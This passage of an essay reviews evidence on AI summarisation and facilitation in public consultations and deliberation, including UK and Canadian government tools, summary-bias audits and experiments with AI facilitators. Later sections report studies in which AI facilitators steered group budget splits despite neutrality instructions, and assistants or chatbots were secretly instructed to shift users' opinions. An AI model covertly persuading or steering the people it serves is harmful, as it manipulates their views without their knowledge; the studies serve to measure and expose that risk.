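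Consult also leaves officials to filter what the public said. They approve the list of themes, and a concern they delete from it can no longer appear in the totals. Under the Department for Transport's process, reviewers may remove themes they consider unimportant for policy. A department could therefore hide an objection, as it could when officials wrote the whole summary. But the software can keep the machine's first list, so an outsider who obtained both versions could see what officials had deleted. Ruth Fox of the Hansard Society, a charity that studies Parliament, told Stokel-Walker that officials need rules on declaring when and how they used AI. A requirement to publish both lists would be a useful addition to such rules.

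### Rules that outsiders can test

A human mediator who drafts a compromise weighs the members' views in ways that nobody else can inspect. In a system like the Habermas Machine, organisers choose an explicit rule for combining views and can change it. The designers' essay describes an earlier version that tried several such rules. Suppose five members rate two drafts out of ten:

| Draft | Ratings | Total | Lowest rating |
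|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 9, 9, 9, 1 | 37 | 1 |
| B | 7, 7, 7, 7, 6 | 34 | 6 |

A rule that adds up the ratings picks draft A, while a rule based only on the least satisfied member's rating picks draft B. Choosing between the two rules is a political decision, but a council could debate it in public before anyone had submitted an opinion. Rules based on ratings do reward exaggeration, since a member who mildly preferred B could rate A at zero. This is one reason the designers moved to rankings.

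An auditor can also run the same replies through a model many times, changing one thing at a time, such as the order of the replies. If the summary keeps shifting in one direction, the change caused the shift. An auditor can't do this with a human moderator, because the moderator and the group both remember the first session. The auditor could compare moderators across many similar groups, but that wouldn't show what a particular moderator did to a particular group.

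The argument has limits, because a model's output varies between runs and with small changes to its instructions. The Department for Transport averaged five runs when testing how well its tool generated themes, and had to rewrite and retest the instructions whenever it changed models. A good score is therefore evidence about the version of the tool and the instructions that were tested.

Anyone can download Consult's code, but outsiders also need the replies themselves to repeat the analysis. According to Parallel Parliament's *Independent Water Commission*, the government has said it is up to the Water Commission whether to publish the replies it received. The evaluations of both tools come from the teams that built them, who had reason to want good scores.

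### Human and AI facilitators

Facilitators of live discussions can slant the outcome too. In an experiment reported in *Who Moderates the Moderators?* (2013), Paolo Spada and James Vreeland found that moderators who were not neutral could influence participants' views. The usual rule that facilitators keep their opinions to themselves should reduce this effect, but it depends on the good faith of the organisers who brief them.

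In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) compared AI and human facilitators. They put 1,475 people into 281 groups and gave each group ten minutes in a text chat to decide which of three fictional cities should host a sporting event. With one point added for each good fact about a city and one subtracted for each bad fact, the best city, Eldoron, scored 6 and Myloria scored 2. But the researchers divided the facts so that Myloria looked best in every member's own notes. Members could discover that Eldoron was better only by pooling what they knew.

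Some groups had no facilitator, and some saw a single reminder to share information. Others had either an extra participant or GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as facilitator. Both the human and AI facilitators had instructions to make sure everyone spoke and to keep track of the pros and cons. The last column of the table gives the share of groups that would have chosen Eldoron if they had simply added up the points for the facts they mentioned.

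| Facilitation | Every member shared a fact | Group chose Eldoron | Would have chosen Eldoron by adding up points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 31% | 60% |
| Reminder | 44% | 21% | 48% |
| Human | 47% | 30% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 23% | 63% |

GPT-4o was better at getting people to contribute. Its groups mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups with no facilitator, and 2.5 more than groups with a human one. It addressed a particular member in 68 per cent of its messages, compared with 25 per cent for the human facilitators. But its groups did not make better decisions. The differences in how often groups chose Eldoron are small enough to be chance, so the experiment doesn't show that GPT-4o made decisions worse either.

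The groups seem to have gone wrong by giving facts about Myloria more weight than facts about the other cities, perhaps because every member had started out preferring it. A lobby that sends all the members of an assembly the same favourable briefing would put them in a similar position. Even if a good facilitator brought out the missing facts, the assembly might still choose what the lobby wanted. Alsobay and colleagues deliberately kept the model from recommending a city, and they suggest that a more forceful model might have corrected the group's bias or introduced one of its own.

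The human facilitators were ordinary participants, so the study can't show how GPT-4o compares with a professional. In the United States, professionals typically charge $1,500 to $3,000 a day. A parish council or tenants' group that can't afford that would be choosing between an AI facilitator and none. The experiment suggests that AI would help such a group hear from everyone. An assembly that meets for several days might also make better use of the extra facts than strangers did in ten minutes.

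### The same error everywhere

Lazar and Manuali object that one model may carry the same bias into every consultation. Defenders can reply that a repeated error is easier to find and fix. One evaluation found that Consult tends to miss themes, and one change to its instructions might reduce the problem in every department. A hundred officials would each need their own evaluation. But this works only if evaluators look for the right error. A test that leaves out uncommon themes will not show whether the tool neglects them.

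Different tools may also make different errors. In tests where humans had coded the replies separately, the Department for Transport's tool found 90 per cent of the themes that humans had marked, but only 71 per cent of its markings matched theirs. It tended to mark too many themes, while Consult marked too few. Consult used GPT-4o when the government first documented it, and the transport tool uses Google's Gemini models. A government that ran both on the same replies could examine the cases where they disagreed. It would lose this check if it adopted a single tool everywhere to save money.

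Relying on a supplier adds another risk. Joanna Bryson, who studies AI ethics at the Hertie School in Berlin, warned in Stokel-Walker's article that outages, sudden changes to a model or pressure from its vendor could alter decisions. Central control lets a government correct an error everywhere, but it would also spread any new error just as widely.

### Who would run the tests

The defenders' case depends on public bodies being able to run the tests that AI makes possible. Weinberg argues that most can't, because they lack the technical staff, procurement rules, audit powers and legal frameworks. A typical body with few technical staff writes a loose specification, the supplier interprets it generously, and the body then waives or barely uses its right to audit the algorithm. These tools also have no international standards like those for monitoring elections. Weinberg therefore wants governments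 to fund staff, standards and open-source platforms before more capable AI.

The UK is a partial exception. Its central government built two tools in-house, tested them on thousands of replies and published both the good and the bad results. It might be able to share that expertise with smaller bodies. MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) describes a pilot by the housing and local government ministry. Five planning authorities, including Hull and Milton Keynes, tried a similar tool called PlanAI and gained about 90 per cent in efficiency. That figure does not show whether the summaries were fair, which is harder to measure.

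Weinberg proposes a stricter requirement, under which independent testers would check that a tool preserves dissenting and uncommon views about as well as human analysts do, and public bodies would refuse to use any tool that fails. The published tests of Consult don't show whether it would pass. The Department for Transport's tool searches for "golden insights", points that only a few people make but that could matter for policy, and reviewers largely accepted the ones it found. However, they had read only a sample of the replies, which will often miss a point that three people in 25,000 have made.

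## Whether AI summaries misrepresent public opinion

The published tests of Consult and the transport tool mostly measure how well the software sorts replies into themes. But ministers and the public usually read a few paragraphs based on those themes, which can mislead them even if the software sorted every reply correctly. Someone has to compare the finished text with the original replies to find out whether it misrepresents them.

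### Accurate but incomplete

Researchers often judge a summary by its precision and recall. Precision is the share of the summary's ideas that came from participants, and recall is the share of participants' ideas that appear in the summary. Suppose participants raise 40 ideas and the summary contains 10, 8 of which came from them. Its precision is 80 per cent (8 out of 10) and its recall is 20 per cent (8 out of 40).

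A check for invented content measures only precision, so it would probably pass this summary. A strict check might flag the two ideas that nobody raised, but deleting them would raise precision to 100 per cent and leave recall at 20 per cent.

A summary is supposed to be short, so low recall is not a fault in itself, but the choice of which ideas to keep can slant it. If 30 of the 40 ideas supported a proposal and 10 opposed it, a summary with six supporting ideas and two opposing ones would keep a fifth of each. A summary with eight supporting ideas and no opposing ones would have the same precision and recall. An auditor therefore has to measure recall separately for each side, which requires the replies as well as the summary. The Canadian government has published both for a large consultation.

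### Canada's consultation on AI

In October 2025 Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal innovation ministry, asked the public what should go into a new national AI strategy. ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026) reports more than 64,600 answers to 26 questions, from over 11,300 people. Language models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google read the answers and sorted them into themes. Officials reviewed the work at several stages and wanted the models to put at least 90 per cent of answers in the right category. They then drafted the report from the models' output, paraphrasing some of it and copying some directly. ISED called the result "thorough, unbiased reporting in record time".

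Mahajan (2026), in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, tested that claim on two of the eight topics: education and skills, and safe AI and public trust. The official summary of each topic is six sentences long. Mahajan removed answers that were in French, very short, duplicated or off topic, which left 2,496 responses on education and 2,757 on trust.

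The main measure is coverage, which is how closely a summary comes to what a given participant said. Software scored how similar each response was in meaning to each summary sentence, from near 0 for unrelated texts to 1 for texts that mean the same. A respondent's coverage is the similarity between the response and whichever of the six sentences is closest to it. Someone whose response scored 0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3 against the six sentences would have a coverage of 0.6. Mahajan counted people as excluded if their coverage was more than one standard deviation below the average. (The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average.)

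To judge the official summaries, Mahajan drew six responses at random, treated them as the summary, and recalculated everyone's coverage. Over 2,000 such draws, average coverage was 0.565 on education and 0.579 on trust. The official summaries scored 0.514 and 0.533, or 9.1 and 8.0 per cent lower.

Overall, 16.9 per cent of respondents counted as excluded on education and 15.3 per cent on trust. The rates varied widely between groups of respondents who had made similar points. Software formed these groups, and a language model read ten typical responses from each group and gave it a name.

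| Topic | Group | Respondents | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Workforce skills for the digital economy | 335 | 0.0% |
| Education | Scepticism towards AI in education | 304 | 0.7% |
| Education | Opposition to AI in society | 387 | 40.3% |
| Education | Critique of how schools adopt technology | 173 | 78.6% |
| Trust | Building public trust in AI | 503 | 0.0% |
| Trust | Rejection of AI | 321 | 33.0% |
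| Trust | Trust through transparency and regulation | 251 | 50.2% |
| Trust | Distrust in technology and oversight | 193 | 88.1% |

### How much the audit proves

The overall exclusion rates are almost useless for judging the summaries, because people count as excluded when their coverage is more than one standard deviation below the average. In any bell-shaped set of scores, about 16 per cent fall below that cut-off. If a much better summary raised everybody's coverage by 0.2, the cut-off would also rise by 0.2, and the same people would count as excluded. Mahajan's other cut-offs have the same problem. On education, the method excluded 31.8 per cent of people at half a standard deviation below the average and 1.6 per cent at two, close to the roughly 31 and 2 per cent that a bell curve would give.

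The comparison with random responses is more informative because the official summaries could have done better. But raw responses have advantages over official prose that are unrelated to fairness. People writing to a consultation tend to use everyday words, so two complaints about AI in schools will resemble each other partly because of their wording. Each random response is also a full answer to up to three questions, while an official sentence has to be compact.

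Length and style affect coverage. Responses in the shortest fifth scored nearly 0.04 lower than the rest after Mahajan adjusted for other features of the writing, and assertive responses scored about 0.02 higher. The official summaries scored only about 0.05 lower than the random responses, so differences in writing could account for much of the gap. Mahajan tested for this by rescoring the official summary after standardising its style, but the main results do not give the score.

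The gap is also less certain than it looks. The averages from the random draws had standard deviations of 0.024 and 0.022, so the official summaries scored about two standard deviations below them. If the scores follow a bell curve, roughly one random draw in 55 would do as badly, but Mahajan reports a probability below one in a thousand. A second measure estimates how far the whole set of responses would have to move to match the six summary sentences, so a lower score is better. On that measure, the official trust summary scored 0.684, no worse than an ordinary random draw, since the draws averaged 0.665 with a standard deviation of 0.024.

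The differences between groups are harder to dismiss. The software used the same measure of meaning to form the groups and to score coverage, so some group was bound to be farthest from the summary, but nothing in the method required it to be a group of critics. On education, the two groups most hostile to AI made up 22 per cent of respondents but 69 per cent of the excluded. On trust, the groups that rejected AI or distrusted its overseers made up 19 per cent of respondents but 65 per cent of the excluded. The same groups were the worst covered when Mahajan repeated the analysis with two other programs for comparing meanings.

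Many critics were still well covered. Only 0.7 per cent of the sceptics about AI in education counted as excluded, and the totals for the trust topic imply that at most about 10 of the 415 sceptics about AI's trustworthiness did. Half of the group labelled "Trust through Transparency and Regulation" counted as excluded, although the official summary opens by linking trust to transparency, accountability and governance. Either the label is wrong or the measure missed people whose main point is in the summary. Mahajan accepts that low coverage suggests exclusion but doesn't prove it, because the score also falls when a summary turns "AI will destroy the teaching profession" into "concerns about job displacement".

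The summaries do omit some of what the worst-covered groups said. Many of the 193 distrustful respondents doubted that anyone could hold technology companies to account. The official summary lists certification, independent audits and oversight bodies as things respondents wanted, but does not mention that some expected oversight to fail. The education critics objected to the exploitation of pupils' data and to corporate capture of educational technology. The six sentences on education mention job losses, environmental harm and "cognitive dependency", but neither of those objections.

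Mahajan also measured precision and recall by extracting key phrases from both texts. Precision was 76.7 per cent and recall 13.2 per cent on education, and 83.3 and 18.2 per cent on trust. Mahajan is wrong to call this imbalance inconsistent with good-faith compression and to argue that a fair summary would have roughly equal scores. A fair summary that kept 8 of 40 ideas and invented none would have a precision of 100 per cent and a recall of 20 per cent. No six-sentence summary could include most of the 2,272 phrases that Mahajan extracted from the education responses.

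Of the 2,392 people who answered on both topics, 154 counted as excluded on both, about three times as many as expected by chance. Mahajan suspects that AI summaries leave out some citizens whatever the subject because their writing is brief or unusual. A simpler explanation may be that someone who opposes AI in schools will probably oppose it elsewhere too.

### The models or the officials

Mahajan attributes the gaps to the way language models summarise. The audit cannot establish this, because it compared the responses with the final text without examining what models and officials did in between. ISED's 90 per cent target would not have prevented omissions, because even if the models had put all 193 distrustful responses in the right category, whoever drafted the summary could still have left the category out.

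Other parts of the report show that the models' summaries kept much of the criticism. The passage on investment includes the phrase "skepticism runs deep", and a section on overall considerations describes stakeholders as divided between optimism about AI and scepticism about its risks. Mahajan's audit covered 12 sentences, none of them from these two passages. The trust summary also mentions "strong skepticism" and demands for strict regulation and penalties. The report's conclusion leaves out those demands, and ISED describes a "general consensus" that trust depends on transparency, accountability and robust governance, supported by certification, audits and AI literacy programmes. The trust summary had included the criticism, so a failure to notice it cannot explain the change.

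In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, the legal scholar Teresa Scassa describes "a rather convenient consensus" around the government's likely plans. Scassa notes that people often put a spin on summaries too, but says that explaining the technology behind a summary can make it seem more objective than it is. Scassa also credits ISED with publishing the raw data quickly, which allowed others to check its work.

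The questions had already narrowed what respondents could easily say. ISED asked how Canada could "build public trust in AI technologies", which leaves little room for someone who thinks the public is right to distrust them. It also asked how to ensure equitable access to AI literacy. This question is the most likely source of a sentence on equitable access to training in the education summary, since the responses gave that sentence only weak support. Some critics never replied, so an audit of the responses cannot recover their views. According to Scassa, civil society groups objected in an open letter to the one-month deadline and to a survey they considered biased, announced a boycott and later opened their own consultation.

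ISED also appointed 28 experts, who produced 32 reports, and analysed the reports in the same way. Geist (2026), a law professor, compared them with the official summary in *An Illusion of Consensus*. According to Geist, the experts said bluntly that Canada does excellent research but fails to turn it into successful companies, while ISED listed parallel priorities. The experts treated speed as decisive and partly blamed government for delays. Some thought that grants protect companies from competition and that government contracts would help them more. Some wanted regulation soon, while others feared that broad rules would hurt Canadian firms. Geist found that these disagreements largely disappeared from the official version, which presented trust as a settled goal.

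Geist made the comparison with help from ChatGPT and Perplexity, another AI service. He gave them the 32 reports and asked for the main themes and areas of disagreement. Asking for disagreements tends to produce them. Even so, the ChatGPT summary he relied on, michaelgeist.ca's *Synthesis of Common Themes Across 32 AI Task Force Submissions* (2026), describes a "striking level of consensus on diagnosis" and narrower differences over policy. So ISED had a good deal of real agreement to report.

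The official text supports some of Geist's complaints. ISED reports "widespread support" for ethical safeguards and streamlined regulation without mentioning the experts who feared overly broad rules. It lists grants among the ways to help companies grow but leaves out the argument that grants do harm. It does discuss procurement, including the idea of government as an anchor customer and the problem of risk-averse purchasing, but not the choice between contracts and grants.

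Readers cannot easily weigh any of this, because ISED writes of "several experts" and "many respondents" without giving numbers. BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* made the same complaint about the public's answers. There is a reasonable argument for vagueness, since people choose whether to respond and so do not represent the public. For that reason, the UK Department for Transport advises its officials to write "a dominant view was" instead of quoting a percentage. Counts of themes would not have measured Canadian opinion, but they would have let readers check the summary against the responses.

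The experts mostly wanted Canada to move faster, while the members of the public whose views were covered worst wanted it to slow down or stop. ISED's text softened both groups' views, which suggests a slant towards agreement more than one towards AI companies. Officials who want to avoid conflict might produce that slant, and so might models told to find common themes. Having a model alone and a team of officials alone summarize the same responses could separate the two causes.

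### Minority views across 18 models

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested summaries written by 18 models and not edited by officials. Zhu and colleagues recruited 3,000 Americans, 300 for each of ten questions, such as whether the government should provide everyone with basic health insurance or how tipping should change. The models summarised samples of 10 to 300 answers. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion, then rated a summary, partly on how well it reflected that opinion.

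The researchers trained a small model on these ratings and used it to score the summaries against individual opinions. Its scores had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. The next-best model they tried as a judge had a correlation of about 0.20.

Software identified minority views by picking out the most unusual answers to each question. On a scale from 0 to 1, the summaries represented these answers worse than the rest by an average of 0.036, compared with 0.001 for randomly chosen groups of the same size. The 0.036 gap is about 0.3 of a point on the raters' five-point scale, where one point equals 0.125.

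The researchers also asked 1,000 people on each of two questions whether they thought most Americans disagreed with them. The summaries represented these self-described minorities worse by up to 0.08, or about two-thirds of a point, on the Trump administration's tariffs, but by only about 0.02 on how AI had changed people's lives. The people who felt outnumbered were almost entirely different from those with unusual ideas. Many of them had written something ordinary, while people with unusual ideas often did not realise their ideas were unusual.

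These gaps do not prove that the summaries were unfair. A short summary should give less space to a view that few people hold, and one of the unusual answers was about using AI to brew kombucha, which a policy summary can safely omit. The judging model may also be worse at recognising unusual opinions that the summary does include. A gap of two-thirds of a point on a contested national policy is more worrying, because the minority disagreed with others about what the government should do.

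All 18 models had the gap, which ranged only from 0.031 to 0.040. The models came from six developers in the United States and China, and the questions covered subjects such as tipping and refugees, in which AI companies have no obvious shared stake. This suggests that the gap comes from the task of summarising or from shared training methods, not from any one company's interests, so a government could not expect to close it by changing supplier.

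The position of an opinion in the input made no consistent difference. The paper's introduction lists order bias among its findings, but the tests in its appendix, which covered two models and up to 1,000 opinions, showed none.

### Who speaks when, and in which language

The order of speeches mattered a good deal in a test of AI summaries of European Parliament debates. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five models summarise 50 debates from 2005 and 2006, containing 1,242 speeches. Another model extracted what each summary attributed to each speaker. The researchers scored these extractions against the original speeches from 0 to 1, giving 0 to any speaker missing from the summary. Three people checked a sample of the extractions and judged 96 per cent accurate.

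They fitted a curve to the scores of early, middle and late speakers. The table gives the scores that the published curves imply. In the last column, the model summarised each speech under set headings, such as the speaker's position and proposals, then combined these notes by heading and wrote the final summary from the combined notes.

| Model | First speaker | Middle speaker | Last speaker | Middle speaker, in stages |
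|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

Claude Sonnet 4's summaries represented the opening speaker's views more than twice as well as those of someone in the middle of the debate. The two small models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, left out many middle speakers altogether. An instruction to give equal attention to all speakers did not significantly change this pattern. Summarizing in stages helped, but partly by giving less attention to the people who spoke first. With Claude Sonnet 4, the opening speaker's score fell from 0.46 to 0.38.

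All five models are older than those a government would buy today, and GPT-5 had little trouble with order. That probably explains part of the difference from Zhu and colleagues' result, since one of the two models in their order test was a smaller version of GPT-5. The tasks also differ. Among 1,000 short opinions, someone in the middle has probably made the same point as someone near the top, so a model that overlooks one of them still covers the point, but a parliamentary summary has to record who said what. A citizens' assembly that wants each table's view in the final report is closer to the parliamentary case. So is a consultation in which officials load the replies in date order, or put companies before individuals, because any error linked to position would then affect the same kind of respondent each time.

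The summaries also represented speakers of languages other than English less faithfully, and summarizing in stages generally did not fix this. The gap remained when the models read the Parliament's official English translations, which suggests that some meaning was lost in translation or that the scoring software handles those languages less well. The estimates for the smaller languages are rough because there were few speeches in them. At Esch-sur-Alzette, where members used seven languages, the same weakness could have affected some tables more than others.

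Most of the models also gave fuller accounts of speeches from left-of-centre parties. The summaries omitted more of what other parties' speakers had said (lower recall) but did not misquote them more often (similar precision). With Phi-4, Cunningham and colleagues could detect this bias only after they had reduced the effect of speaking order, because the summaries had left out so many speakers that party made no visible difference.

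### Checks on the British transport tool

A model may do worse with replies that contain slang or poor English, which may come more often from some social groups. The Department for Transport tested for this by comparing its tool's theme labels with human coders' labels across demographic groups, and found no evidence of systematic differences in accuracy. Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias* reported that the tool was less accurate for certain groups, but the evaluation does not support that.

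The result is only partly reassuring. If the tool and the human coders misread slang in the same way, they would agree and the test would miss the problem. The test also covered age and similar characteristics but not opinions. The Canadian data did include opinions, but it had no demographic details. Even if the tool were equally accurate for every age group, it could treat supporters and opponents of a road scheme quite differently. Where a consultation asks people to tick "support" or "oppose" before explaining themselves, the department could compare the tool's accuracy for the two sides.

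The department relies on people to check the tool's list of themes. Without their corrections, the tool found about 75 per cent of the themes that human analysts had identified in the same replies. In live consultations, officials corrected its list after reading a random sample of replies. The tool's first draft contained 90 per cent of the themes on their final list, but officials may have been anchored by the draft, which would have raised that figure.

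The department calculates how many replies officials must read to be about 95 per cent confident that no main theme is missing. This method is more likely to miss rare views. Reading 150 random replies gives a 95 per cent chance of finding a point that 2 per cent of people made. An official would have to read about 3,000 to have the same chance of finding a point that one person in a thousand made. In a consultation with 25,000 replies, one in a thousand is 25 people, perhaps all the residents of one street.

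## Whether AI facilitators and slanted text change what people conclude

Experiments with a comparison group can show whether a slanted AI summary changes people's minds, which audits can't do because they compare one text with another.

### Dividing $7,200 among charities

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, published in June 2026, Aaron Parisi and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 879 online participants, in groups of three, divide $7,200 of real money among nine charities. Each group went through three rounds, with three different charities in each. In each round, members divided a budget privately, discussed it in a text chat for five minutes, then divided it again privately. The researchers told them that groups in closer agreement would have more say over where the money went.

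The first study, with 204 people, compared three models as facilitators: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini. The second, with 675 people, used only Gemini and had three rounds. One had no facilitator, and in another Gemini mostly summarised. In the remaining round, it watched for problems, such as one person dominating or a group agreeing without giving reasons, and stepped in with a question. The researchers told both versions to stay neutral and introduce no ideas of their own.

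They measured agreement with a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (disagreement observed ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

If three members propose 50/30/20, 40/40/20 and 60/20/20, the squared difference between two members' figures for the same charity averages 133. Between any two of the nine figures, regardless of charity, it averages 450. Alpha is therefore 1 − 133/450, or about 0.70. Parisi and colleagues rescaled alpha so that 100 means complete agreement and 25 means no more agreement than chance. On that scale, this group would score 78.

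Facilitation did not significantly improve agreement. In the second study, scores rose by an average of 7.1 points without a facilitator, 8.5 with the summariser and 7.1 with the questioner. There was hardly any room for improvement, because members already scored about 88 before they talked, and at least half of the unfacilitated discussions ended in complete or almost complete agreement.

However, the score measures how closely members agree, whatever they agree on. A group that unanimously chooses 50/50/0 scores 100, as does one that unanimously chooses 40/30/30. The researchers found that the Global Fund for Women's share of the budget was 5.5 percentage points lower with the questioner than without a facilitator, and 3.8 points lower with the summariser. Three charities split each budget, so 5.5 points is about a sixth of an average share.

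Chance is an unlikely explanation for this result, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. With nine charities and two facilitators there were 18 comparisons, and about one would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance. The reported probability for this charity was below 0.1 per cent, low enough to survive a correction for 18 comparisons. But only about 75 groups considered each charity under each condition, and the members of a group usually finished with nearly the same split. A test that treated their three answers as independent would make the evidence look stronger than it is. Parisi and colleagues call the steering analysis exploratory, and they chose their sample size to detect changes in agreement rather than steering.

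### Repeating an unusual proposal

Parisi and colleagues suggest that the facilitators steered groups by repeating what members had said. If one person proposes an unusual split and the facilitator restates it, the group stays close to that figure. A recap may also make the proposal seem more respectable than it did coming from one stranger.

In a session from the first study, three people had to choose between two animal charities and one that houses orphans. One had given 40 per cent to each animal charity and 20 per cent to the orphans. Another had given everything to the animals but offered to change. Gemini restated both splits and pointed out that the second might leave the orphans with nothing. The first member then said 50 per cent for each animal charity would be fine too. Gemini proposed 50/50/0, asked if anyone wanted to argue for a "smaller symbolic percentage" for the orphans,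 and repeated the split in its next two messages until everyone had accepted it. The group might have reached this split without Gemini, since all three had favoured animals from the start, but Gemini had presented the most extreme proposal as the group's likely decision and described the alternative as a token gesture.

GPT-5 mini was more direct. In one session it opened by proposing three splits, and a participant answered "option b". This happened under the first study's brief instructions, which asked the model to help the group reach an exact split and did not forbid it to suggest one.

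The anchoring explanation does not fit the figures perfectly. The summariser restated proposals more than the questioner did, yet the women's charity lost more under the questioner. That difference may be noise, or the questions may have had their own effect, since members asked to justify a choice may drop one that is hard to defend. Repeating unusual proposals should also raise a charity's share in some groups and lower it in others, so it would lower the average only if the unusual proposals were mostly low. However, the shifts were larger for charities on which unaided people disagreed more, as anchoring would predict.

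### Feeling included

Participants preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. Ninety people gave this reason for preferring the AI summariser, and 106 gave it for preferring the AI questioner. Those who preferred talking without a facilitator did not mention inclusion.

The transcripts show no such improvement. Parisi and colleagues measured inequality as the variance in the number of messages each member sent, which is zero if everyone sends the same number. The variance was 2.22 without a facilitator, 2.39 with the summariser and 2.14 with the questioner, so participation was about as unequal in all three conditions. Groups of three sent 14 messages a round with either facilitator and 15 without one.

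Even the feeling of inclusion appeared only in people's explanations, not in their ratings. When they rated how "heard and understood" they had felt after each round, the average was 4.5 out of 5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with one. Parisi and colleagues also write that people trusted the process more when facilitators steered them. Their published questionnaire has no question about trust, and satisfaction averaged 4.5 in every condition of the second study, so this claim seems to rest on people's preference for facilitators. Because satisfaction was the same with or without steering, a satisfaction survey after an assembly would not show an organiser that the facilitator had moved the result.

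The decisions were also unusually easy. Nobody stood to lose anything, members all had the same information, and they were rewarded for agreeing, which gave them a reason to accept any figure already proposed. An assembly that needs 80 per cent support for a recommendation creates a similar but weaker incentive. Longer discussions might give people time to question an anchor, or give the facilitator more chances to repeat it. Parisi and colleagues also had no human facilitators for comparison, and Spada and Vreeland's experiment had already shown that human moderators who take sides can influence a group.

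An experiment in Finland addresses some of these gaps. *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, describes a spring 2026 trial in which about 400 university students deliberated about AI in higher education. The researchers independently varied whether AI helped participants learn about the topic and whether it helped combine their viewpoints. They surveyed knowledge, attitudes and trust, and the design should let them separate the effect of the briefing from the effect of the summarising. The abstract reports no results.

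### Help with writing an opinion

An AI mediator may influence people before a discussion starts. Designers have proposed private assistants that help each participant put a view into words, and other researchers have tested the effects of slanting such an assistant toward a particular view.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote unaided. The rest had a GPT-3 assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused for three-quarters of a second. The researchers had secretly instructed one group's assistant to argue that social media is good for society and the other group's to argue that it is bad. Writers could accept a suggestion word by word, ask for another or ignore it.

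Some time after the writing task, so that the purpose would be less obvious, participants answered a survey that included the question of whether social media is good for society. Another 500 people judged the opinions in the posts. Both the posts and the survey answers shifted considerably towards the assistant's side, although participants chose their own words throughout and nobody openly tried to persuade them.

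With only an opening instruction, GPT-3 tended to follow writers who argued strongly for the other side, so the researchers inserted a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence each time the model made a suggestion. They chose an extreme slant to learn how far such a tool could move people. An ordinary assistant that adapts to each writer would probably pull a group less in any one direction, though somebody who controlled its instructions could slant it the same way.

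Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues ran two further experiments, with 2,582 people in total, for *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (2024). The attitudes participants expressed, both in their writing and in a survey afterwards, moved towards the assistant's position, and most did not notice that the suggestions were biased. Science News covered the work in *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* when it appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026, and reported that the topics included the death penalty, standardised testing in schools and voting rights for people convicted of felonies. Many people already have opinions on these subjects, so the effect is not confined to questions like the one about social media.

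*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation based on how people worked with an assistant that took a side on social media. Writers usually search their memory for something to say, but when the assistant made suggestions, they began to evaluate its ideas and build on them. They may reject a bad suggestion, but the suggestions all come from one side, and writers have less occasion to remember arguments the assistant never raises.

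These experiments measured attitudes soon after people had written something, and some participants may only have wanted to be consistent with what they had just typed. Even that would matter in a deliberative process, because the summariser receives the written opinions. An auditor who compared the summary with the opinions, as Mahajan did in Canada, would find that they agreed, because the slant was already in the opinions.

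### Covert and open persuasion

The evidence outside writing tasks is less alarming. Weibo, a large Chinese social media platform, shows AI summaries of what its users are posting. Liu and Zhang (2026) found that the summaries were too positive because the model tended to select positive posts and then exaggerated their tone. Using difference-in-differences, a method that compares changes over time with and without an intervention, they found that the summaries had no significant effect on public sentiment.

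That result does not rule out a small effect, and it concerns emotion more than opinions on policy. Weibo users can also pick up the mood by reading the posts. A minister who reads only the summary of a consultation, or an assembly member who has only a recap of what the other tables discussed, has no such check.

A field experiment published in November 2026 gives stronger reason to doubt that covert influence is powerful. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first had a chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second had an ordinary chatbot. The third had an ordinary chatbot and then a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

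Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. The first shift would take someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 51st, and the second to about the 64th. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because they make people have persuasive conversations, which a chatbot can't do in ordinary life.

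The covert chatbot could influence its user's view of the economic policy only when the user mentioned it, and people ask chatbots about plenty of other things. Members of an assembly on housing discuss the subject for days, and an AI mediator takes part in every session. They would get as much exposure as the people in the open conversation, without any warning that the mediator favoured a side.

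Openness is unlikely to explain why the single conversation was so effective. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested whether telling people about a chatbot's persuasive aim protects them. In one condition, people saw a card before the chat that stated this aim and printed the chatbot's exact instructions. Disclosure made the chatbot less persuasive. The study used 60 British policy positions on which AI had already proved highly persuasive, so the finding may not carry over to subjects where AI has little effect. Still, if disclosure weakens persuasion, hiding the aim should not explain why the covert chatbot did so badly, and it more likely did badly because it had few chances to argue.

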